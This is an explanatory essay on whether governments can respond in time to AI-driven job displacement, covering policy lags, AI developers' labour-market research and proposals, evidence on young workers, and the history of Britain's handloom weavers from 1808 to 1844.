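# Whether governments will respond in time to AI's effects on jobs and society

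## What the argument says and what "in time" means

AI systems can already do part of the work of programmers, lawyers, translators and other office workers. People still disagree about how many of those workers will lose their jobs and how quickly. The developers of the most advanced models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, study the question themselves, and some of their leaders have issued stark warnings. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years, according to the Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025).

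Most of that harm has not happened. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, but it did find an "AI employment gap" for young workers, which had widened to 19%. Displacement here means the loss of a job, or of most of its tasks, because a machine or a competitor now does the work. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or that people already use it for, so a translator may have very high exposure and still keep her job.

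Even if the warnings are right, a fairly simple argument suggests that nobody should count on governments to act on them soon enough.

### The argument in five steps

1. AI developers can measure how their systems affect jobs, and can publish warnings.
2. They cannot levy taxes, run unemployment insurance or pass laws. Only governments can do these things at scale.
3. So what happens to displaced workers depends largely on what governments do, and when.
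4. Governments have often acted late.
5. So published research does not by itself protect anyone.

The unemployment insurance in step 2 is the main existing help for Americans who lose a job. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* describes it as a joint federal-state programme that temporarily replaces part of the wages of people who lose work through no fault of their own.

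The developers themselves accept most of this. In the research agenda of its in-house institute, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it can see early evidence from inside the company about jobs such as software engineering. Government statisticians have no such view. Brookings' *How tech firms should address job concerns and skill development* (2026) says private firms hold data that officials cannot analyse, which leaves policymakers to "fly blind". On step 2, Amodei has said that "at some point, the government will need to step in" (eWeek, *Anthropic Boss Warns AI Job Losses Are Coming*). On step 3, OpenAI says that earlier technological transitions "required proactive political choices" before growth brought wider security (Noema, *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*).

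*Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Amodei, states step 4 most plainly. It compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses". Amodei also comes close to conceding step 5, writing that the measures Anthropic had backed until then, including data collection on AI's labour effects, "are not enough".

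### Where the objections land

Step 1 draws the most criticism, some of it about the data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) points out that companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate the layoffs they attribute to AI, and that a tally of losses misses the net effect on employment. This is a good objection to counting press releases. It applies less to developers' records of how people use their models, although Anthropic (2026), in its Economic Policy Framework, grants that data from one company "cannot tell the whole story".

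Another complaint is that the predicted harm is small even if the prediction comes true. Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, calculates that losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs over five years would amount to about six weeks of normal labour-market churn (ITIF, *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation*, 2025). The arithmetic may well be right, but churn consists largely of people who leave one job and start another, so it is a poor measure for jobs that do not come back.

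The simplest objection is that the harm has not shown up. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence* finds no evidence of widespread job losses, though it acknowledges that younger workers entering some professions face genuine pressure. That matches the Stanford result. But it settles little about timing, because the early stage of a real harm can look like a false alarm for years.

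Critics also distrust the AI developers making the argument. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that some regard OpenAI's policy ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". This distrust is a reason to check a developer's numbers and read its proposals warily, but it doesn't weaken step 2, because a company cannot run an unemployment system whatever its motives.

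The objection to step 2 itself is that developers can do more than publish. Brookings wants companies to invest in workforce development, and Anthropic accepts that firms, itself included, shape the transition by how they deploy AI. Both points seem fair, but a company still has no power to insure the workers of firms it has never dealt with.

The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a think tank focused on workers' pay and conditions, disputes the diagnosis behind step 3. Its economists argue that talk of AI distracts from the root cause, excess employer power, and that the best "AI policy" would be stronger social insurance, easier union organising and lower unemployment. Two of those three remedies require legislation or public money, and the third usually does. The objection therefore mainly affects what governments should do, not how much depends on them.

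Step 4 is a claim about history, and it faces two kinds of objection. First, delay can be wise. Amodei grants that governments have "grave powers" and that it is usually best if they do not use them hastily; a government that does not act on a false alarm has done its job. Second, governments may lack workable proposals rather than speed. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, argues that political will is building but that there are no politically viable proposals for it to support, so a legislature could move quickly and pass something useless. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) similarly judges that many of OpenAI's ideas would become viable only after disruption severe enough to rearrange American political coalitions. If so, the disruption would come before the law, as step 4 predicts.

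Almost nobody disputes step 5 as worded, because "by itself" makes the claim so weak. Manning, in *Predicting AI's Impact on Work*, argues that policymakers would make better decisions if they could foresee AI's effects on labour markets. That is compatible with step 5 but rules out the stronger reading, on which research is useless.

### Three lags and a deadline

"Late" needs a definition. The economist Milton Friedman supplied most of one while explaining why governments struggle to counter recessions. Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, split the total delay into the lag between the need for action and the recognition of that need, the lag between recognition and action, and the lag between action and its effects. Adapted to displacement, the three become:

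- the recognition lag (R), from the start of a harm until the government accepts that it is happening;
- the decision lag (D), from that acceptance until the government adopts a law or programme;
- the delivery lag (L), from adoption until help reaches the first people it was meant for.

Let T be the time from the start of the harm until it becomes hard to reverse. A response is in time if R + D + L < T.

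The Kennedy tax cut shows how large the left-hand side can get. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, advisers proposed the cut to John F. Kennedy in 1960 as a remedy for that year's recession. Kennedy recommended it to Congress in 1962, and Congress passed it in 1964, three years after the recession ended.

Friedman's third lag ends when a measure affects the wider economy, whereas the delivery lag ends at the first payment. This makes the test lenient, because a government could pass it by paying a few people promptly and leaving everyone else to wait. Coverage, the share of the people harmed who receive the help, therefore has to be measured separately. It is often low before any shock begins. According to International Labour Organization figures that Anthropic cites, only 52% of the world's population has any social protection.

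T is much harder to estimate. The best evidence comes from recessions, and it suggests that the effects of job loss last well after the economy recovers. In *The Damage Done by Recessions and How to Respond*, Boushey, Nunn and colleagues (2019) report that after the American recession of 2007 to 2009, unemployment peaked at 10% in October 2009 and did not fall back below 5% until late 2016. The share of people aged 25 to 54 in work regained its pre-recession level only in late 2018. They also cite an earlier study of white men who left college between 1979 and 1989. Those who graduated into high unemployment started on lower pay and went on earning less as they moved up the job ladder. Economists call such lasting effects hysteresis, and Blinder (2016), in *Fiscal Policy Reconsidered*, treats the possibility of hysteresis as a reason to end recessions quickly.

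It is unclear how far this carries over to AI. After a recession, employers resume hiring, often for the same kinds of work, but an automated job may be gone for good, which would make T shorter. On the other hand, displacement in a growing economy leaves vacancies elsewhere, which a recession does not. In remarks from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Anton Korinek, an economist on leave at Anthropic, says that societies may have "only a few years" to adapt to AI, compared with decades for steam and electricity, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more guarded, arguing that forecasts diverge sharply because they depend on many things that are hard to predict, including how fast AI spreads through the economy and how well workers adapt.

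### An illustration with numbers

The figures in this example are invented to show how the lags add up. Suppose AI displaces 50,000 workers a month, and the government needs 12 months to accept that this is happening, 18 months to pass a law and 6 months to make the first payment. The lags total 36 months, so 1.8 million people (36 × 50,000) lose their jobs before anyone receives help.

An automatic trigger is a rule that starts or extends help when an indicator such as unemployment passes a set level, with no new vote. If the law in this example already contained one, the decision lag would disappear, the total lag would fall to 18 months, and the number of people displaced before the first payment would halve, from 1.8 million to 900,000.

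Some of these people would find other work unaided, so the totals measure job losses, not lasting damage. A rough measure of the damage is the number of people who would reach long-term unemployment, usually defined as 27 weeks of searching, or about six months, before the first payment. If nobody in the example found work in the meantime, that would be 1.5 million people, everyone displaced in the first 30 months. With the trigger, it would be 600,000, everyone displaced in the first 12 months.

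Even an automatic trigger has to wait for statistics to be collected, and Macmillan's *Implementing Fiscal Policy* notes that most macroeconomic data appear at least a quarter after the fact. Friedman's scheme leaves out this delay. It gives an automatic response some processing time but no recognition lag, which would make the illustration too pessimistic. The choice of indicator matters even more. The United States has had a trigger for longer unemployment benefits since 1970, but Anthropic observes that it can fire late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to legislate emergency extensions. Displacement that falls mainly on people entering a few professions might barely move the national unemployment rate, and then a trigger tied to that rate would not fire.

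### What people conclude from it

Four conclusions are common, and each works on a different part of the inequality.

Calls for more research aim mostly at the recognition lag. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement urging deeper study of AI's economic effects. The statement, quoted in the MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026), also called for work to begin on "incentives, guardrails, and institutions". In the illustration, halving the recognition lag with better data would bring help before another 300,000 people lost their jobs, which is worthwhile but a third of what the trigger achieves.

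Others want rules prepared in advance. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* proposes a national unemployment system whose support expands automatically when layoffs spike. The case for it does not require a confident forecast, because the extra money goes out only if layoffs spike. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence*, from November 2026, calls uncertainty "no excuse" for failing to enact help now.

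A third group would place duties on AI developers and the firms that use their products. A bill from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would require major companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* argues that AI companies should pay into the safety net, and warns against reserving help for workers from particular industries.

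The last option the argument points to is slower deployment, which lowers the number of people displaced each month and may also lengthen T. At half the pace, 25,000 a month, the original 36 months of delay would leave 900,000 people displaced before the first payment, the same number as with the trigger. Anthropic would support rules that manage the pace of displacement if unemployment reached about 10%, provided they bind every firm. Leicht doubts that barriers to adoption would hold, since firms would find workarounds and foreign competitors would keep adopting AI. Rules that slow deployment would also be subject to the same lags, because a government must pass them.

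Showing that governments are in fact late requires evidence from actual cases, which this arithmetic does not provide. Comparing the British handloom weavers of 1808 with American office workers in 2026, for example, requires the same five facts about each: the dates of the warning, the law and the first help, the coverage, and the result, including whether the feared harm happened at all.

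## What AI developers publish and propose about jobs

In the United States, many of the warnings about AI and jobs come from the companies that build AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both employ economists and publish figures on how people use their models at work, and in 2026 each published proposals for governments. Both companies earn more when their models do more work, so their findings need checking against research from other sources.

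### From conversations to occupations

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and datasets about how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, an American database that lists the tasks in each of about 800 occupations, and then to the occupation that typically performs that task. If someone asks Claude to find the bug in a program, the conversation counts towards software developers. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) also had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether the person was working, studying or doing something personal, and how much Claude decided on its own.

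Anthropic found more than 3,000 different work tasks in that edition's sample, but the ten most common made up 24% of conversations, and most of the heavily used tasks involved coding. The figures for programmers therefore rest on far more data than those for most other occupations. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) replaced the earlier seven-day samples with continuous ones. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May, which is some evidence that the classification reflects what people are doing.

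The figures describe tasks, though, not workers. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot conclusively identify the jobs of the people making the requests. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) found that 43.5% of occupation-specific messages to ChatGPT concerned tasks that historically belong to another occupation. The figures also don't show whether anyone has lost work. A shop owner who has Claude write an advertisement adds to the figure for marketing whether she used to pay an agency or didn't advertise at all.

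Anthropic also has data only on its own customers. In April 2026 it began surveying them and linking their answers to their usage. Of the roughly 9,700 people in the linked sample, only 12% were women, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. One in ten respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, while more than a third put a junior colleague's chance above 60%. The answers are some evidence of how regular Claude users feel but little evidence about the workforce as a whole.

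The most important missing fact is what the employer did next. A log showing that Claude wrote a report doesn't show whether the firm then dismissed the analyst who used to write it, gave her more reports to write, or hired a second analyst because reports now cost less to produce.

### Anthropic's study of unemployment and hiring

In March 2026 two Anthropic economists tried to fill this gap by joining the usage data to a government survey. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, built a measure called observed exposure, in four steps:

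1. Take each O*NET task and a published rating of whether a language model could make it at least twice as fast.
2. Count the task as covered only if the rating says it is feasible and people already use Claude for it at work often enough.
3. Give full weight to tasks that users hand over completely, and half weight to tasks they do together with Claude.
4. Average over all the tasks in the occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

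In a hypothetical occupation, workers spend 40% of their time on tasks that Claude's users automate, 20% on tasks that users do with Claude's help, and 40% on tasks that nobody uses Claude for. The occupation's observed exposure is (0.4 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.5, or 50%.

Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%, and data-entry workers scored 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, scored zero. Actual use was far below what was rated possible. Massenkoff and McCrory never observed anyone using Claude to authorise drug refills, for example, though that task is rated fully feasible. In computing and mathematical jobs, models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered 33%.

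They then compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the zero-exposure group in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, unemployment had risen slightly more among the exposed workers, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The method can detect a gap of roughly 1 percentage point, so the result rules out a large effect on unemployment up to early 2026, but not a small one.

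Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting new jobs in occupations exposed to AI was 14% lower than in 2022, with no such fall among older workers. The result was only just statistically significant, and Massenkoff and McCrory point out that the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, found different ones or gone back to school. TechInformed notes that Anthropic corrected the hiring chart on 8 March because it had swapped the labels of the two groups.

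Anthropic's chief executive had warned of unemployment as high as 20%, but a study by the company's own economists found almost no effect from AI so far. That is a reason to take the study seriously, since a company looking for support for its warnings would have wanted a different result.

### OpenAI's map of jobs at risk

OpenAI has concentrated instead on where pressure on jobs would appear first. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) sorts more than 900 occupations, covering 99.7% of American employment, by three properties, including exposure to AI and human necessity, meaning whether the law, a personal relationship or physical work requires a person. Court reporters, for example, rank near the top for exposure, but most American jurisdictions require a human to certify the transcript.

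The remaining property is demand elasticity, or how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose AI lets each graphic designer produce 10% more, and prices fall by 10%. Studios will need more designers if customers buy 15% more design work, but fewer if they buy only 3% more.

Richmond estimated that 18% of jobs, or about 27 million, face a higher risk of automation in the short term. Another 24% may shrink as the work is reorganised around the tasks that still need people, 12% could grow, and 46% should see less immediate change. People used ChatGPT about three times as much for work in the high-risk jobs as for work in jobs under less immediate pressure.

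Richmond repeatedly notes that these are not forecasts of job losses. The human necessity and elasticity estimates both come from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, which estimated for each occupation how demand would respond to a 10% price cut. Richmond calls the elasticities rough indicators. The usage data support the claim that people already use ChatGPT for this work, but they can't confirm the model's estimates of how customers and employers will react. In June 2026, OpenAI extended the same framework to the European Union.

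### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most worrying evidence comes from outside the AI companies. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. They found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks, and it remained when they excluded technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely.

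Brynjolfsson and colleagues' August 2026 revision produced the 19% gap mentioned earlier, up from 15% in July 2025. Leng Mou (2026), in *Young People's Predicament Is More Than "Harder to Find Work"*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, explains that the figure measures how far young people in highly exposed occupations have fallen behind others of their age, compared with past trends, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs to AI, and that most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap as a correlation. They report that it narrows when they control for education, that some of it predates the spread of generative AI, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys.

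Much of the criticism concerns timing. One reply, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), argues the point in its title. Interest rates, which rose in the same period, are a rival explanation because higher rates discourage hiring. According to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), an economist named Tucker found a 12.4% decline for workers aged 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded in February 2026 that their firm-adjusted decline becomes statistically visible only in 2024, and that exposed occupations do not appear especially sensitive to interest rates. Their check does not entirely rule out an interest-rate effect.

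Evidence from Denmark is harder to reconcile with an AI explanation. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the decline there was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI, as one would expect if AI were the cause. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes American data from the expense-management company Ramp and the data firm Revelio Labs in which heavy adopters of AI increased their early-career headcount by 10 to 12% compared with similar firms that adopted it more slowly. Two Harvard economists, Lichtinger and Hosseini, replied that growing firms may simply spend more on everything, including AI.

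In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined whether the missing young workers were unemployed in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the labour market. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but this wider measure showed no significant increase in 2026 either.

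This conflicts with the payroll data less than it seems to. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but now works in a café is missing from the count of young programmers. She does not add to unemployment, though her loss may be considerable.

Brookings adds that results depend on which measure of AI exposure researchers use, and that tariffs, remote work and over-hiring during the pandemic could each explain part of the pattern. It seems fairly clear that young people are having a harder time getting into these occupations. But in December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, economists still had not agreed on how much of this was due to AI, so a government waiting for them to agree would not yet have acted.

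### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Employers' own statements suggest a much larger effect. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports figures from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements. Employers cited AI for 142,393 American job cuts in 2026 up to November, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 figure was 21% of all cuts.

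This count depends on the reasons employers choose to give, and critics of such tallies have argued that employers may gain by naming AI or by avoiding it. Since 2025, New York's labour department has asked employers to disclose on their official layoff notices whether AI was involved. No notice cited AI in the following year. It seems more likely that companies are giving the press and the state different reasons than that AI caused none of New York's large layoffs, although the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that companies lack clear guidance on what counts and whether they must answer.

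The monthly swings probably also have more to do with when a few large companies make announcements than with changes in the technology. Challenger's chief revenue officer described AI as "back in a big way" in November after three quiet months from August to October. Some employers that announced cuts in November tied them to long-term plans for how the work gets done, which may mean that AI has not yet taken over the tasks.

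The Challenger total could overstate AI's part in layoffs and still understate its effect on jobs. If the payroll research is right, AI's main effect is that firms hire fewer young people, and a count of announced layoffs doesn't include people who were never hired.

### Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework

Anthropic's June 2026 proposals for the US government begin with three foundations. The first is better measurement, including rules that would make AI companies and other firms report how they deploy AI and what happens to their workforce. The second is a small government unit that would track AI's spread through the economy by sector and flag signs that a response is needed. The third is for states to modernise their unemployment insurance payment systems, many of which were overwhelmed in the pandemic.

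The rest of the framework matches measures to three levels of unemployment.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main measure | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts, eventually for every American | Wage insurance, easier occupational licensing, tax credits for retaining and retraining staff, training grants, better job matching |
| 2 | About 10% | Unemployment insurance that lasts longer and extends automatically | Help for workers in badly affected industries; monthly payments for people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job |
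| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, moving towards a common minimum | More public investment in care, teaching and similar work; possible new taxes, basic income or a public wealth fund |

The accounts in Tier 1 would hold investments, possibly including shares in AI companies, that people could draw on to retrain or move. Anthropic admits that the accounts would not help workers displaced soon, because the money needs years to grow. Wage insurance pays part of the difference in wages when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, and the evidence for it is better in the United States than in Canada or Germany. Anthropic names options for Tier 3 but says it is not yet ready to advocate any particular one.

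This arrangement serves young people rather badly. The evidence of harm today is strongest for them, but wage insurance and retention credits help people who have jobs or have just lost one. Training grants could help someone looking for a first job, but the monthly payments for people who cannot find one start only in Tier 2.

In Anthropic's own research, Massenkoff and McCrory describe a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment among the most exposed quarter of the workforce doubles from 3% to 6%. That would add only 0.75 points to the national rate (0.25 × 3). Starting from 4%, unemployment would reach about 4.75%, and the country would still be in Tier 1.

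They also calculate that if every worker in the most exposed tenth lost their job, national unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%. By the same arithmetic, reaching 10% would take about two thirds of those workers being out of work at once (6 of the 9 percentage points). Windfall Trust makes a similar criticism, calling unemployment a lagging measure and suggesting hiring and labour-force participation instead. Anthropic also tells governments to watch participation, underemployment and wages, but unemployment remains the primary trigger.

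The most unusual part of the framework is Anthropic's support, from Tier 2 onward, for rules on how fast firms roll out AI and displace workers, provided the rules bind every firm. Anthropic draws on economic theory by Korinek and Stiglitz, which holds that introducing a technology in stages can be better if it causes large disruption and governments have only imperfect ways to compensate the losers. Windfall Trust reads the proposal as support for slowing AI development, but under Anthropic's wording a government could, for example, limit how quickly insurers replace claims staff and leave Anthropic free to train stronger models.

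Anthropic committed $350 million when it announced the framework. Of this, $200 million goes to a fund for large trials and evaluations of public policies, and $150 million to a national fellowship programme for people early in their careers, who would help communities benefit from AI. Reports differ on how much Anthropic pledged, but both of the usual figures are correct.

The pledge is much larger than the $10 million that Anthropic had committed to its economic research programme the previous autumn, but neither part of it is a benefit for displaced workers. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal by Mittal and Manning to assist workers displaced by automation, through a programme that could start at around $700 million a year. The entire pledge would pay for six months of that programme. The trials may still be valuable, because a government can design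 a law faster if it already knows which programmes work.

### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI published *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* in April 2026, two months before Anthropic's framework. Eleven of the ideas concern the economy, and nine concern safety and oversight. The economic ideas include a public fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth, benefits that follow workers from job to job, and a formal say for employees in how their workplace uses AI. The Decoder also lists higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings, and trials of a four-day week at full pay.

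The idea closest to Anthropic's is a safety net in which cash, training and wage insurance expand automatically when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". Such a threshold could detect damage confined to a few professions, but somebody would have to establish that AI caused it, and the dispute over the payroll data shows how long that can take. A trigger based on a fall in employment within an occupation, whatever the cause, might detect the same damage without anyone having to establish the cause first.

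OpenAI calls the proposals in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) exploratory. It has committed less money to them than Anthropic has to its own, offering research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. More than 400 people and organisations had sent in responses by June.

### What developers can do besides publish

AI developers not only publish research but also design the products, and design seems to affect how much work people hand over to AI. Anthropic's June report compares blog posts and articles that people produced with different Claude products. A typical user went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and Cowork products. In Claude Code, which Anthropic built for longer and more independent work, the typical session contained a single human prompt.

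People who want to delegate may choose Claude Code. But Claude's autonomy still differed between products when Anthropic compared sessions running on the same model, and Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model. If young people's employment is weakening mainly in occupations where AI automates tasks, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, then product decisions may affect employment.

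Developers also control when they release a model and what they charge for it. Anthropic argues that a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to firms that do not. This is largely true when customers can switch easily, but it is also a convenient belief for a company that would rather not slow down. The argument does not apply to everything a developer might do. Anthropic says it already offers training to business customers and encourages them to redesign junior roles instead of cutting them. Customers decide whether to do so, and Anthropic concedes that voluntary action is no substitute for a government response.

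Developers also have the power to choose which policies to support and when. In October 2025 Anthropic listed taxes on computing power or on tokens, the units of text that a model processes, among ideas for a moderate scenario with measurable job losses. It said these taxes deserved serious study even though they would reduce its own revenue. In the June 2026 framework, levies on AI use, the measure that would cost Anthropic most directly, appear only in the last tier, Tier 3, once unemployment has passed its historical peak. Anthropic did not present the October list as company policy, and the list defined its scenarios differently, so the later placement may not be a retreat.

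OpenAI faces similar suspicions. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, points out that its proposals appeared as the company faced growing competition and prepared to go public. The economist Tom Cunningham made a more serious charge when he left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relays reporting by WIRED. At least one other member of the economics team had left. Unnamed sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job displacement.

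OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that as the leading company putting AI into the world it was "expected to take agency for the outcomes". His message could be a call to pair bad news with solutions, or a reason to withhold the bad news.

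OpenAI's April 2026 report, which put 18% of jobs at higher risk, shows that the company will publish uncomfortable numbers. But readers can't tell what OpenAI decided not to publish, and the same is true of Anthropic's studies. Outside researchers can check part of the work, but they depend on what the companies choose to release. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, uses Anthropic's published data to separate occupations where people mostly automate tasks from those where they mostly work alongside AI. The reporting rules in Anthropic's framework would make disclosure a legal duty for Anthropic and its competitors. Until a government adopts such rules, developers can narrow, delay or stop their publications at any time.

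## The British handloom weavers, 1808 to 1844

Handloom weavers made cloth on looms they powered themselves, usually in their own cottages. Merchants supplied the yarn, collected the finished cloth and paid by the piece. Mechanisation made these weavers richer at first. Factories began spinning cotton by machine in the 1770s and 1780s, yarn became cheap, and merchants needed many more people to weave it. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) estimates that the number of cotton weavers in Britain rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820.

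High pay gave inventors a reason to mechanise weaving as well. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, patented a power loom in the 1780s but never made it profitable. William Horrocks of Stockport succeeded with a design he patented in 1802, although it averaged only 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. Factory owners could still profit from it because they ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women, who earned less than handloom weavers. A new machine for preparing the yarn also let one worker and an assistant run two looms. By 1836 power looms averaged about 100 passes a minute.

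Allen's figures for the cotton trade, rounded here to the nearest thousand, show how the machines took over:

| Year | Share of cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 0% | Hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,000 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | 109,000 | 188,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

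Between 1820 and 1832, power looms took more than half the market, but the number of handloom weavers fell by only 5%. Most weavers kept working and earned less, so a policy triggered automatically by unemployment would probably not have taken effect.

### One weaver's wages

In 1835 John Maxwell, a Scottish MP, told the House of Commons about a weaver who had testified to a select committee. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the man had earned 26 to 27 shillings a week in 1797 but only 5 shillings and 6 pence in 1834, when he worked two hours a day longer. Maxwell said the weekly wage had once bought 281 pounds of flour and now bought 81.

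The figure of 281 pounds of flour is a mistake. It is the average for four foods. According to the committee's numbers, given in Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), the earlier wage bought 100 pounds of flour, 142 of oatmeal, 826 of potatoes or 55 of meat.

The evidence for the fall in wages is stronger. Economists now rely mainly on a series that the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910, in which a handloom weaver's weekly pay falls from 20s in 1806 to 8s 3d in 1820 and 6s 3d in 1830. Pay therefore fell 69% in 24 years, compared with the fall of about 79% over 37 years that Maxwell's witness reported. Wood's series begins too late to include the 1790s, when pay was very high. Weavers petitioning Parliament had a reason to exaggerate, but Wood also found a steep fall near Colne, in Lancashire, where a family of six could earn 52s a week in 1814 and only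 12s in 1833.

The witness's comparison starts from an unusually good year. Allen calculates that from 1793 to 1817 weavers earned on average 93% more than they would have if their pay had kept its earlier ratio to a building labourer's. Without a premium of that size, the 1797 wage would have been about 14s, and the fall to 5s 6d would still have been 60%.

The power loom is unlikely to have caused all of this, because on Wood's figures pay had already fallen by 59% by 1820, when machines wove only a tenth of the cloth. Allen puts the collapse later, in the 1820s. Wartime trade restrictions and the ease with which newcomers could learn to weave probably caused much of the early decline, and the power loom then removed any chance of recovery.

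### What the inquiries recommended

In May 1808 George Rose, a minister, asked the Commons for permission to introduce a minimum wage for cotton weavers. Hansard records that he did so because the weavers had asked for it, with their employers' consent, and "not from a conviction of the propriety" of the idea. Sir Robert Peel disputed that many employers agreed, and blamed the distress on the closing of foreign markets. Others warned that employers would dismiss workers. Rose withdrew the proposal, and a committee that year called a minimum wage "wholly inadmissible in principle".

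When Lancashire weavers tried again in 1809, the Commons took no action on their petition. Rose told members that the earlier committee "could suggest no relief", according to Hansard. A further committee in 1811 considered petitions from Manchester, Bolton and Paisley and also rejected any interference with the freedom to bargain over pay.

The next important inquiry was by the Select Committee on Emigration. In an 1827 report, reprinted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, it agreed with a manufacturers' relief committee that there was "little hope" that a revival in trade would restore the weavers' work. The Select Committee calculated that £75,000 would settle more than 1,200 families in North America. The relief committee offered £25,000 if others found the remaining £50,000. Even with full funding, the scheme would have resettled only about 1% of handloom weavers, assuming two weavers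 to a family.

In May 1834 Maxwell asked for a select committee on the weavers themselves. Charles Poulett Thomson, speaking for the government, objected that it would create hopes "which could not be realized", according to Hansard. The committee sat anyway, and the Commons reappointed it in March 1835. By then the minister responsible was Alexander Baring, who had been a member of the 1834 committee but had not attended because he thought little could be done. He did not oppose the new inquiry, but according to Hansard he told the House that he expected no good to come of it.

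The committee blamed machinery, taxes, changes to the currency, exports of British yarn and competition among manufacturers working for low profits. It recommended a bill by John Fielden, an MP and cotton manufacturer, that would have let manufacturers set legally binding local rates of pay. The plan had little support even within the committee, where 15 of the 67 members voted for it and 10 voted against.

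Later in 1835, Maxwell moved for leave to introduce the bill. Thomson, now President of the Board of Trade, mentioned the three volumes of evidence and asked, "Who had read them, or what effect had they produced?" Fielden spoke at length in support, but the reporter could not hear him. The Commons refused leave by 129 votes to 41, so it never debated the bill's details.

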